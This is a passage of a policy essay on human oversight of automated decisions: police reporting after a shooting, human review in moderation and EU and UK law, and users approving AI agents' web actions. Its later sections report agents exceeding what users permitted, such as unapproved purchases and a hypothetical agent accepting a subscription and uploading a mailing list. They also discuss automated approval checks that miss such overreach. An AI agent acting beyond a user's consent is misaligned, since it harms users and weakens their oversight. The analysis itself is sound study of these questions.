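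The best argument for a legal duty to report is that the company may be the only one that knows about a threat, and calling the police takes little effort. OpenAI's privacy policy already let it share users' data with the authorities to protect the public, as Tom's Hardware notes, but left the decision to the company. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, objects that the people who look at the safety systems are the same people who make money from them. A legal duty would make a manager who feared bad publicity also consider the legal consequences of not reporting.

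In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026) argues against lower thresholds for reporting. He warns that users could face police investigations or worse, and that the same standards would presumably extend to emails, text messages and stored documents, and so to nearly everything people write. If one in a thousand accounts like Van Rootselaar's belonged to a future attacker, reporting all of them would send the police after 999 harmless people for every attacker. Some of those people would be in a mental-health crisis, when a visit from armed officers can be dangerous. Others would stop confiding in the chatbot and might not confide in anyone else.

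If a company is liable for attacks it fails to report but never for reporting innocent people, it will report too many people, much as Joseph learns to remove posts when his employer punishes him only for leaving up ones he should have removed. If the duty to report begins only when a reviewer has read the conversation, the company can reduce its legal risk by employing fewer reviewers.

A narrow reporting duty could avoid some of these problems. Whenever a trained reviewer concludes that a user poses a serious threat to other people, the company would have to report the user or write down why it didn't, and an outside body could inspect those reasons. This would have covered the June decision if the plaintiffs' account is right. It would spare most people who write about violence, since a software flag alone wouldn't trigger the duty. But a manager could avoid the duty by discouraging reviewers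 from calling any threat "credible".

As a first step, Geist wants companies to disclose their standards for reporting to the police and to publish how many reports they make each year. This would let legislators see how a standard works before deciding whether to change it, though it wouldn't require a company to decide a case in any particular way.

### Who could have decided otherwise

Suppose the plaintiffs are right that the reviewers recommended a referral. The reviewers couldn't call the police on the company's behalf, but one of them could have called anyway, breaking the confidentiality rules that OpenAI says bind its reviewers. That might have been right if she was sure that people would otherwise die, but she probably wasn't sure. And a company whose reviewers called the police whenever a manager disagreed with them would report more people like Mark. It is hard to blame the reviewers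 for stopping after they raised the alarm inside the company and were overruled.

The leaders who declined to alert the police had the power to do so. It is unclear from the public accounts whether they read the conversations or only heard about them. If a leader thought the threat was real and refused only because it had no date, he bears much of the responsibility, since the privacy policy didn't prevent him from making an exception. If he was thinking about the company's reputation, as the plaintiffs allege and Kwon denies, his decision was worse. If he read everything and honestly judged it to be fantasy, he may only have misjudged a difficult case.

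The people who wrote the standard may never have heard of Van Rootselaar, but they could have foreseen that some people who plan violence won't give a chatbot the details. The best evidence that this mattered is OpenAI's revision of the standard, since the company says it would now report the same conversations. They also had a reason for caution, because a looser standard would have exposed more harmless users to the police, and OpenAI says it weighs the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause. The people who wrote the standard are responsible for how they weighed these risks, but to show that they did it badly, one would need to know how many harmless people OpenAI would have reported under a looser standard.

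Someone could also have reopened the case. O'Leary's letter says that OpenAI had changed its referral criteria "over the past several months". Global News asked exactly when and got no answer. If the new criteria were in force before 10 February, a reviewer checking old bans against them could have found this case, which by OpenAI's own later account called for a report. Solomon later said that OpenAI would review its earlier cases this way, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the company didn't specifically confirm it.

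Nobody knows whether a call in June would have prevented the shooting. The officers might have searched the house again, or they might have filed the report and done nothing, as the campus police more or less did in Tarasoff's case. This uncertainty matters more for liability, where the plaintiffs may have to show that OpenAI's silence contributed to the deaths, than for moral responsibility. People should call for help even when it may come too late, as they should if they see a house on fire.

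### Judging June after February

Anyone who reads the June conversations now knows what happened in February. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who are told how a historical event ended rate that ending as more likely than people who aren't told do, and hardly notice that the knowledge has influenced them. A violent fantasy that a reasonable reviewer might have doubted can look like a stated plan once its author has killed eight people.

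The reviewers' alleged recommendation is better evidence, because it came eight months before the shooting. But the public heard about it only because of the shooting. The leaders' hesitation would look more reasonable if the same team had recommended calling the police about 200 users that year and 199 of them hurt nobody, but ignoring one of only three such recommendations would look reckless. OpenAI could help to settle this by publishing how many the team made.

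OpenAI's defence also relies on things that nobody knew in June. Its lawyers point out that Van Rootselaar's use of ChatGPT fell from about 30 messages a day to about three from November, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. The fall in November can't justify a decision made five months earlier. The absence of the school proves little either, since a threat against people at a mall would also have been worth reporting. (The province and the school district speak of more than 29,000 messages, so the two sides seem to be counting differently.)

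Hindsight also affects how people judge Mark's case. Because the police found him innocent, the reviewer who looked at his photos seems careless. If he had been an abuser, many people would have praised her for the same decision on the same evidence.

Geist suggests judging OpenAI by its process and whether the company followed it. That reduces the influence of the outcome, but a company can faithfully follow a bad process. A fairer test would be to give experienced threat assessors the June conversations along with those of other users whom OpenAI flagged for violence, without telling them who later attacked anyone. If nearly all of them would have reported Van Rootselaar to the police but few of the others, the leaders should have known better. If they would have reported half of the users, hers was a much harder case than it looks today. Judge Corley's order makes Van Rootselaar's conversations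 public, but the test would also need those of people who never hurt anyone, and they have a good claim to privacy.

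## The right to have a person decide

People at Google looked at Mark's photos, and he still lost his account. A right to have a person decide would have helped him only if that person had also read the nurse's message and had the power to restore the account. Many users still want such a right, and European law gives them several versions of it. Their value depends on what a person adds to a decision, especially if the software makes fewer mistakes than a person would.

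### What a person might add

The most familiar argument is that people catch errors that machines miss. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, and she didn't get federal housing assistance. The mistake was found only because one conscientious person looked into it.

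Huq also mentions the city of Flint, Michigan, which used a machine-learning tool to find defective water pipes. The tool worked very well, but in 2018 the city abandoned it under pressure from residents and went back to human judgment, which had a far lower hit rate. Having a person decide where to dig did not help the families whose defective pipes stayed in the ground.

If the software is more accurate overall, this argument supports human review only in cases where people do better or know something the software doesn't. Some appeals are such cases. Ivana's explanation of her screenshot, for example, was new information, though a language model could have read it too.

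In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that whoever passes judgment should also be subject to judgment, however accurate the alternatives are. They call this role-reversibility, and their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a man of theft knows that another jury could one day try her, which gives her a reason to take care. It also makes the verdict a form of self-rule, because people who live under the law are applying it to each other. Since a machine can't be put on trial, they conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

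Joseph meets this standard only in part. He probably has a social media account, and software could delete his posts too. But he lives in another country, has no shop to lose and has never been the target of that slur. A volunteer who moderates a forum where she also posts is closer to a juror. If role-reversibility matters, it matters which person decides, and a company that sends every appeal to contractors abroad could honour a right to a human decision while achieving little role-reversibility. The argument seems stronger for decisions that may lead to prison than for a company's choice of what to host.

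Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that role-reversibility serves further goals, which a legal system with AI judges might achieve in other ways. For example, if the aim is to make judges careful, thorough testing might make a machine just as reliable. But no test will satisfy someone who thinks that only people subject to a rule should apply it to others.

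Mercy means sparing someone a penalty that he deserves. Suppose a man whose brother has just died in a car crash writes "I'll kill you" under the other driver's profile. The model is right to flag the comment as a threat. A reviewer might delete it but leave his account open, because she can tell that he wrote it in grief. Better software wouldn't weaken the case for letting her decide, since the software made no mistake. *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) argues that a humane legal system needs mercy and that nobody could automate it even in principle. Software that went easy on people who had recently posted about a death would still be following a rule, but a reviewer can be merciful where no rule tells her to be.

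Joseph can't show mercy either if his supervisor counts every departure from the rulebook as an error. And reviewers who are free to depart from it may show mercy mostly to people who resemble them.

Other arguments appeal to people's interest in taking part in decisions about them and hearing the reasons. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, suggests that people want humans involved because they want decisions they can understand and argue about. He concludes that high-stakes decisions should not be automated until machines can deliberate with people on people's own terms. Language models can now discuss a decision for as long as the user likes, so this argument no longer clearly requires a human. A chatbot may have no power to change the result, but many customer-service employees don't either.

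Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* that individuals should have a right to contest AI decisions. They model this right on due process, the principle that authorities must follow fair procedures before they take something from a person. Such a right might have done more for Mark than the reviewers who looked at his photos, if it had required someone at Google to respond to his explanation.

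The weaker version of the argument from dignity, which holds that a human decision-maker matters because she listens, leads to much the same demand. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise the idea that human decisions are so flawed that handing them to machines would be an improvement. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to settle the matter by comparing error rates, but it is weaker in practice because reviewers like Joseph don't have time for such considerations.

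### Huq's case against a general right

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, writes mainly about the state, which uses software to help decide who gets welfare or bail. He examines four kinds of justification for a right to a human decision:

- Human decisions might be more accurate across the whole population.
- The person affected has an interest in taking part and in giving and hearing reasons.
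- A machine's way of deciding might itself be defective, for instance because it doesn't consider each person individually.
- Machine decisions might harm other people or society.

He finds that none of them supports a general right. He also thinks machines are suited only to decisions that officials make in large numbers and for which there is enough past data, which excludes many matters that now go to trial. Content moderation would easily meet both conditions.

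He also doubts that human and machine decisions are as different as they seem. People design the software and decide how to use it, so the dispute is mostly about *when* a person takes part. Before Ivana wrote her post, the policy writer, the labellers and the manager had all helped decide what would happen to it. A right to a human decision would add someone who takes part afterwards.

Huq would prefer a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises this as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. Calibration in the engineers' sense wouldn't be enough to protect people like Ivana. Huq seems to mean more than that, since he expects the right to address most worries about due process, privacy and discrimination.

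But Ivana would find it hard to use, because she would need thousands of other people's posts, and someone to analyse them, to show that the model is unreliable for posts like hers. A right to human review would only require her to explain her own post. Huq's arguments are strong against putting a person into every decision, but much weaker against letting someone ask for a person when the decision is serious and they have something to say about it.

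### What EU law gives people

The best-known version of the right is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives a person "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way. The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention. Deleting one screenshot is probably too minor to count, but closing an account through which a bakery gets half its orders might well be serious enough.

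A company may still leave such a decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on the contract or on consent, it must allow her to have a human intervene, to express her view and to contest the decision. The right to have a person decide is therefore often only a right to have a person review what software has already decided.

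Article 22 also applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and Clyde complains that a company can avoid it simply by setting up a human review department. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had turned down a woman after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She wanted to know how SCHUFA had arrived at her score, but the agency treated the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions.

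In December 2023 the Court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in the woman's protection, because SCHUFA would say it had decided nothing and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

The Court did not say how strongly a decision must rely on a score before the score itself counts as the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan almost every time. If reviewers at Ivana's network followed the model that often when closing accounts, a judge might treat the model's score as the decision, although that score stays inside the company. If they overruled it in one case in five, the answer would be much less clear. American courts have faced the same problem. Huq describes a 2016 ruling in which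 Wisconsin's Supreme Court said that a risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can safely stay in the community.

In February 2025 the EU court expanded what people can learn about such decisions. An Austrian woman had been refused a cheap mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula was not enough. The ruling partly meets the demand for reasons without requiring a person to make the decision.

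The Digital Services Act also covers smaller decisions. Under Article 20, all but small platforms must give users at least six months to complain, free of charge, about decisions such as deleting a post, suspending an account or leaving up a reported post. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide these complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff", and "not solely on the basis of automated means". If Ivana lived in the EU, this would apply to her screenshot.

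However, "supervision" can be read loosely. A platform might let a model decide all complaints while a qualified employee checks one in a hundred. The employee would be on the loop and arguably supervising, but the other 99% of decisions would rest on automated means alone, which seems hard to reconcile with the second half of the rule.

The EU's 2024 directive on platform work states this right most clearly, for couriers, drivers and other people who get their work through an app. A person must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform has to reply in writing within two weeks. People who oversee the automated systems must have the competence, training and authority to overrule them, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. Joseph would benefit from that last protection, but it doesn't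 cover him because he reviews posts, not workers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. This would widen the exception companies are most likely to use, but people would still have the right to human intervention afterwards.

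### The British reform

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, allows companies to automate most significant decisions if they provide safeguards. They must tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as a person's health, religion or ethnic origin.

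The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing this has to consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and a minister can make regulations about what counts. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, says in its AI guidance that a reviewer's involvement must be active and not just a token gesture. The reviewer should weigh the system's recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to overrule the recommendation.

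A British user may now face a fully automated decision in more situations, which could be seen as a loss, but the reform also removes a bad incentive. A company that may openly let its software decide, and must offer a human to those who object, has less reason to put someone like Joseph in front of a score just so it can deny that the decision was automated. Whether users are better off depends mostly on how many find out that they can object and on who answers their objections.

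### When the person only confirms

In *Liable, but Not in Control*, Wagner (2019) uses the term "quasi-automation" for otherwise automated systems that include a person only to rubber-stamp their decisions. One of his examples is a border police officer who receives a tip from software that has analysed passengers' flight records and social media. She can in theory ignore the tip, but she has little time, since border guards in the EU have about 12 seconds per traveller, and Wagner thinks she is very unlikely to ignore any. The police also use searches to test whether the software picks the right people, so even a search that finds nothing is useful to them. If she searches an innocent passenger, she is legally responsible, but there is no comparable way to hold the software's developers liable.

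Facebook's moderators are another of Wagner's examples. When he wrote, they often had only a few seconds per item, and algorithms chose what they saw and then checked their answers for consistency. He suspects that part of their job was to give the impression that people were in charge.

He proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. Joseph does badly on most of them.

| Criterion | What suggests quasi-automation | Joseph's job |
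|---|---|---|
| Time | The person has little time for the task. | He has 2.4 minutes per post and would need ten for Ivana's. |
| Qualification | The person is poorly qualified for it. | He knows the rules well but nothing about Ivana's town. |
| Liability | The person will bear much of the liability if the system fails. | He could lose his job, but nobody is likely to sue him. |
| Support | The person gets little psychological or other help with a stressful task. | He reads threats and slurs all day and can rarely stop to talk about them. |
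| Adaptation | The person has to adapt to the system. | The software sets the order and the pace. |
| Information | The person can't see everything relevant. | His screen doesn't show whom the slur was aimed at. |
| Agency | The person can't change the decision or hardly ever does. | He can overrule the model, but then he has to write a report. |

Wagner took part of this from the body that then represented the EU's data-protection authorities. In 2017 it advised that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the available data.

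Heavy liability can be a sign that a company wants someone to blame, but Wagner also thinks that people with more power should accept more liability. A surgeon, for example, is liable for a good deal but does not rubber-stamp operations. The warning sign must therefore be liability that is out of proportion to what the person can do.

Both careful and careless reviewers may also rarely disagree with the model. If it gets 2% of cases wrong, a perfect reviewer would overrule it in only 2% of cases, so her record would look much like that of someone who always clicks "agree". An inspector would learn more by planting cases that the model is known to get wrong and checking whether the reviewer catches them.

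Wagner wants the rules for fully automated decisions to apply to quasi-automated ones too. Hiring people merely to click would then no longer exempt a company from those rules, but giving its reviewers enough time, training and information to decide for themselves still would. An appeals court in Amsterdam reasoned similarly in 2023. It treated Uber's deactivations of several drivers' accounts as automated decisions under Article 22 because the Uber employees involved had played little more than a symbolic part.

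### What happens to appeals

Meta promises that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. This sounds stronger than most of these laws, because it rules out letting a model decide under supervision. But a user still has to reach that person, and Dupré reports that one Meta employee told the Guardian this had become much harder, even for people who know someone at the company.

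Infobae reports that on 4 June 2026 the Oversight Board recommended clearer explanations when Meta disables an account, and more effective appeals with human review in difficult cases. In the second recommendation, the Board appears to ask for less than Meta had already promised in March. It may have doubted that the promise was enough, or it may have wanted people involved before the last step. The recommendation also does not specify whether people or software would identify the difficult cases. If software does, someone like Ivana may never reach a person, because her post looks like an ordinary slur.

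Meta doesn't have to follow the Oversight Board's policy recommendations. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), written for Meta, states that the company had responded to 326 of them by December, but a response can be a refusal.

Users in the EU can also take disputes to an outside body. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 and could accept about half of them, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Its staff check whether a platform followed its own policies, taking human rights into account. They disagreed with the platform in 59% of the 2,907 cases in which they had seen the content. The figure was 52% for posts that platforms had removed and 35% for suspended accounts, the latter based on fewer than 150 cases.

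Like the Appeals Centre's figure for hate speech, these percentages cover only disputed decisions, but they show that review by someone outside the company often changes the result. In December 2025, for example, a Czech photographer complained that Facebook had deleted an artistic nude, even though the nipples were blurred as Meta's rules require. The Appeals Centre recommended restoring the photo for adults, and Meta did so in March. Three months is a long wait for one photo, and the Appeals Centre takes 65 days on average to decide.

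In most cases, the Appeals Centre never saw the disputed content. If a platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the Appeals Centre may decide for the user by default. It made 7,378 such decisions in that year, more than twice as many as it made after looking at the content. Users won about 88% of the time across both kinds of decision, mostly because platforms hadn't sent the content. A user who wins by default still has no independent opinion on whether she broke a rule. Platforms don't have to follow the decisions, and they don't consistently tell the Appeals Centre whether they have.

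Account suspensions are the worst case. The Public's *Facebook leaves no room for appeal* reports that Meta provided evidence in fewer than 100 of 4,600 disputes about blocked accounts. Appeals Centre Europe asks for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, but platforms sometimes reply that they can't find it, or send only the text of the user's profile. In some cases there may be no such post, because the platform closed the account over how its owner logs in and whom she contacts. But then it should be able to send the evidence it did use. Without that evidence, nobody outside Meta can tell what the person who made the final decision was looking at.

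### The appeals nobody answered

Repro Uncensored's count of suspected censorship also includes appeals. Infobae found a documented response in 98 (about a third) of the 296 cases in which people reported appealing.

Repro Uncensored recorded 657 incidents in the first half of 2026. Infobae reports that 514 of them involved Meta, a figure from Tech Times's description of the group's report. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), which relays the Guardian, gives all 657 as account takedowns on Meta. The lower figure is much more likely to be right, because the group's case list also includes suspensions on X, and a total with a breakdown is easy to mistake for a figure about Meta alone. If 514 is right, the Meta cases from that half year come to about two and a half times the total for 2025, rather than more than three times.

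Even the right number is a poor measure of how often platforms make mistakes. People report their own cases to the group, which focuses on subjects such as reproductive health and civil rights. The group describes its published list as a selection. A single event can also add many cases. From 19 June, more than 120 LGBTQI+ and feminist accounts in Türkiye were suspended or restricted during a crackdown there. If the group counted each account as an incident, they would make up nearly a fifth of the half-year total. If the pressure came from the state, a human reviewer at the platform might not have been able to help those users.

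The figure of 98 in 296 has similar limits. Some users may have got an answer without telling the group, and others may still have been waiting. Someone whose account is restored after a day has little reason to contact a campaign group. The documented responses may also have been automated or incorrect.

The Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh has a better record of what happened to its appeals, because it submitted them itself. Meta didn't respond to nearly half of the 2,828 appeals that the group sent on behalf of users, according to *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content* (Hamit, 2026). These cases aren't typical either, since 7amleh deals with people who believe that Meta has wronged them. But they date from 2021 to 2025, so most of the unanswered appeals came before Meta announced that language models would take over more of its reviews.

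The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive, how long they typically take to decide them and how often they reverse a decision. These figures cover everyone in the EU who complains, so they are a better guide than any campaign group's list, but they don't show how many complaints a person read.

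## People who approve what AI agents do on the Web

When Ivana lets an AI agent act for her online, she reviews its actions herself, whereas a complaint about her deleted post goes to Joseph, a stranger who works for the platform. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as filling in forms or buying goods. Most agents stop at certain points to ask the user for permission. Ivana knows much more about her own affairs than Joseph does, so she ought to be better at judging them. But nobody trains or pays her to do this, and she has to fit it around running her bakery.

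### An order of flour

Suppose Ivana tells an agent to order 100 kilos of rye flour by Friday for less than $150. The agent opens suppliers' websites, reads the pages and picks an offer. It then enters the bakery's address in the order form, perhaps after signing in to her account, and pays. An early mistake carries over to the later steps. If the agent overlooks that the cheapest price is only for subscribers, it may fill in the form correctly and still buy something she didn't want.

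Developers stop their agents at different points. The table draws on OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*.

| Step | ChatGPT | Gemini in Chrome | Claude in Chrome, in manual mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a supplier's site | It asks before visiting a new site. | Ivana approves a plan, and Gemini chooses the sites. | Ivana approves a plan that lists the sites. |
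| Filling in forms | She types her password into a separate secure form. | It aims to ask before submitting a form. | It asks before entering sensitive information. |
| Paying | It asks her to confirm. | It may ask her to take over and pay herself. | It may not buy anything, even with her permission. |

These safeguards can fail. Google warns that Gemini might complete a purchase without permission, and AARP reports that OpenAI's early agent Operator once spent $31 on a dozen eggs.

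Users can also choose to get fewer approval requests. For connected services such as email, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings that range from asking about everything to allowing all supported actions. At work, the person who builds the agent may make that choice instead. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, agents need a person's approval by default before they change anything, but the builder can change this setting.

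Meta launched an agent called Muse in the United States in September 2026. *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless a second agent, Sentinel, approves it. Muse also checks with the user before it buys something or sends an email. It can pay with a single-use card number from a service called Link, which guarantees free returns, according to SiliconANGLE. Approving the wrong order matters less if the user can return it for free, but a sent email can't be taken back.

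### Fifty requests a day

Suppose a user gets 50 requests a day from an agent, and one in 1,000 would do harm, for instance by paying a fraudulent shop. The user would get a harmful request about every 20 days. Ten million such users would get 500,000 harmful requests a day, and even if they stopped 90% of those, 50,000 would go through. Tyagi's *Amazon, Meta Reportedly Discuss Restoring Muse Shopping Bot Access* says that more than ten million people had set up Muse by 21 October, though most of them probably get far fewer than 50 requests a day.

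Stopping 90% of harmful requests would take more care than most people can justify. If a user spends 30 seconds on each request, reviewing them takes 25 minutes a day, or more than eight hours for every harmful request she meets. When the usual harm is a $40 mistake, she would do better to click "allow" every time and accept the loss. After weeks of approvals that turned out fine, she also learns to assume that "allow" is the right answer, and automation bias adds to the effect. But the one request that would empty her account arrives among hundreds that she has stopped reading. Her calculation also leaves out harm to other people.

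Users of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs computer programs, approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone is little evidence that users are careless, since careful users would also approve nearly everything if most requests are harmless.

An experiment in the same article is better evidence. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers work on a programming task and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the ten million users were no better than the average tester, 432,000 harmful requests a day would go through instead of 50,000.

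The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and a payment is easier to understand than a programmer's command. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automated check that blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers refused only six that the check would have allowed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the total only to 943.

### Who decides the rest

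In August, Anthropic made this check the default in Claude Code on most of its paid plans, and in October it announced the same for most Claude apps. Software now handles most of the approvals that users used to give. In Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta's executives give a similar reason for having Muse ask only about sensitive actions, saying that people who must approve every small action may start to do it reflexively.

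In the invented example, suppose software settles 48 of the 50 daily requests and passes two to the user, and that the requests it passes on include 80% of the harmful ones. One in 50 of the requests she sees is now harmful, and she has time to read them. If each user stops 90% of the harmful requests she sees, 140,000 harmful actions a day go through across all users, about a third as many as when users click through everything.

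But 100,000 of those actions never reached a person, because the developer decided them in advance when it chose what the software would allow. If Ivana approves all 50 requests herself, the developer can say that she agreed to each of them, however little she read. For the 48 it settles for her, it can say only that she accepted the automatic setting, which is a weak claim if she never chose it. Claude's browser panel, for instance, starts in automatic mode, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*.

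A developer can also ask users to approve larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual requests. Some surely reject plans for being clumsy rather than dangerous, but they do seem to read them. Ivana would probably notice the words "monthly delivery" in a short plan. But the agent may write the plan before it has seen the supplier's terms, in which case the plan would omit a subscription that appears only at the checkout.

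### What Ivana agreed to

Suppose Ivana approves a request that reads "Pay $140 for 100 kg of rye flour, delivery Friday." A month later another 100 kg arrives, because the agent accepted a subscription. The supplier also starts writing to her customers, because the agent uploaded her mailing list in return for a discount.

On the narrowest view, a person who approves an AI agent's request to order flour is responsible only for that one order, because it is all the request showed her. This protects her from surprises, but a developer could make her responsible for more by adding thirty pages of terms to every request.

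Google's help page takes nearly the opposite position. It tells users "You're responsible for Gemini's actions during a task", including mistakes and unexpected purchases. Since the same page warns that Gemini may buy something without permission, a user could have to answer for a purchase she was never asked to approve. One argument for this is that Ivana chose to use an agent and benefits from it, much as a shopkeeper benefits from an assistant and answers for his mistakes. But a shopkeeper can train her assistant and watch him work, whereas a developer can change Ivana's agent without her noticing. Developers can benefit from the agent's purchases too. Meta expects a small commission on purchases through Muse, as UA.News' *Amazon and Meta discuss Muse AI agent's access to online store* reports.

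It seems fairer to hold her responsible for what she could have foreseen. If this supplier has pushed subscriptions on her before, she bears some responsibility for the second delivery. But she had no reason to expect that buying flour would involve her customers' addresses. The developer may well have foreseen both problems, because it can study how the agent fails for millions of people. Who should pay for the unwanted flour is a separate question, and the legal answer may be different.

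*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test of the automated check that Anthropic's engineers built, using 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than the user wanted. The check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, it had identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed change to a program has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

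Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that approval steps often protect the company, because it can blame the person who clicked. They say a person who approves an agent's actions needs enough time, as Joseph does, and a system that enforces her refusals. She also needs to know why the agent proposes an action, what data it used and whether anyone can undo the result. The request about the flour gave Ivana only the price, quantity and date.

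Medsker and Virmani want developers to give agents as few permissions as possible and to be honest about what the agents can do, and they want the firms that deploy agents to make sure people can really overrule them. Under this division of responsibility, the developer is mainly to blame if its agent could upload a mailing list without asking. If a bakery chain gave its staff an agent and switched off the approvals, the chain would share the blame. Ivana would be to blame for the subscription if the request had said "monthly" in large letters and she had approved it anyway.

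Few rulings so far cover what agents say or buy. Medsker and Virmani describe a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a British Columbia tribunal rejected this and awarded Moffatt C$812. If Ivana's agent promised a supplier a year of orders, the supplier might likewise expect Ivana to answer for it. But Air Canada could have tested its chatbot before customers used it, and a baker can hardly test an agent that a technology company runs.

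### Amazon blocks Muse

Ivana's approval also doesn't settle whether a website has to let her agent in. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 because Perplexity's browser, Comet, could log in to customers' Amazon accounts and place orders. A judge temporarily barred Comet's agent from the store in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, this was the first ruling by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users may legally access online platforms.

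The court said that Perplexity's users, rather than Perplexity, were accessing Amazon, because Comet needs a user's direction, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. The ruling concerns laws against hacking and doesn't make users answer for everything their agents buy. But under the reasoning that lets Ivana send an agent to a store, she is the one who went there. The lawsuit continues, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon now alleges Perplexity's own servers contradict what it told the appeals court.

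Amazon blocked Meta's Muse AI in September, less than two weeks after its launch. It had first asked Meta to exclude the store. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* reports that customers who tried to shop with Muse saw a warning that an "unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions of use they had accepted.

In Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*, Amazon says that Meta never sought permission, that Muse doesn't identify itself and that it appears to capture and store customers' login details. Amazon adds that Muse can open order histories when a user tells it to. Meta replies that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, because they go into secure storage that Muse can use without reading. Both companies could be right about the passwords, since Meta doesn't deny storing them. But Meta's reply doesn't address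 the complaint that Muse doesn't identify itself.

Perplexity argued in its dispute with Amazon that an agent has the same permissions as its user, while Amazon wanted agents to identify themselves and accept the site's decision, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. Asking agents to identify themselves seems reasonable, because a store that notices a hundred strange orders needs to know whom to call. It is also feasible, since OpenAI signs its cloud browser's requests so that website operators can verify where they come from, and it accepts that each site decides whether to let the browser in. The drawback for users is that stores can then turn agents away for reasons unrelated to safety.

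Amazon has other reasons for the block. Tyagi puts its advertising business at $68.6 billion, and an agent could skip the ads. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says that outside agents might be welcome in return for a "fair exchange of value". Herrera (2026) reports in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* that by late November the two companies were discussing an end to the block, with advertising and search results as key issues. If they agreed that Muse would favour Amazon's advertisers, Ivana would still approve every purchase, but she might not know why Muse had picked that flour.

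Amazon also runs an agent, Buy for Me, that shops on other companies' sites. Amazon says the agent identifies itself and that brands can opt out. A small brand that has never heard of Buy for Me can hardly opt out, so Amazon asks for more consent from Meta than from such a brand.

### People nobody asked

Large stores can block an agent or negotiate with its developer. Smaller recipients mostly have to deal with whatever agents send them. One task OpenAI suggests for ChatGPT is requesting quotes from businesses. If 40 couples a week want a wedding cake in a city with ten bakeries, and each couple writes to two of them, each bakery gets eight requests a week on average. At 15 minutes each, they take two hours to answer. If agents write to all ten bakeries for every couple, each bakery gets 40 requests and needs ten hours, although the city orders no more cakes than before. The agent would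 probably have asked each couple before sending anything, and each couple approved a message that was harmless on its own.

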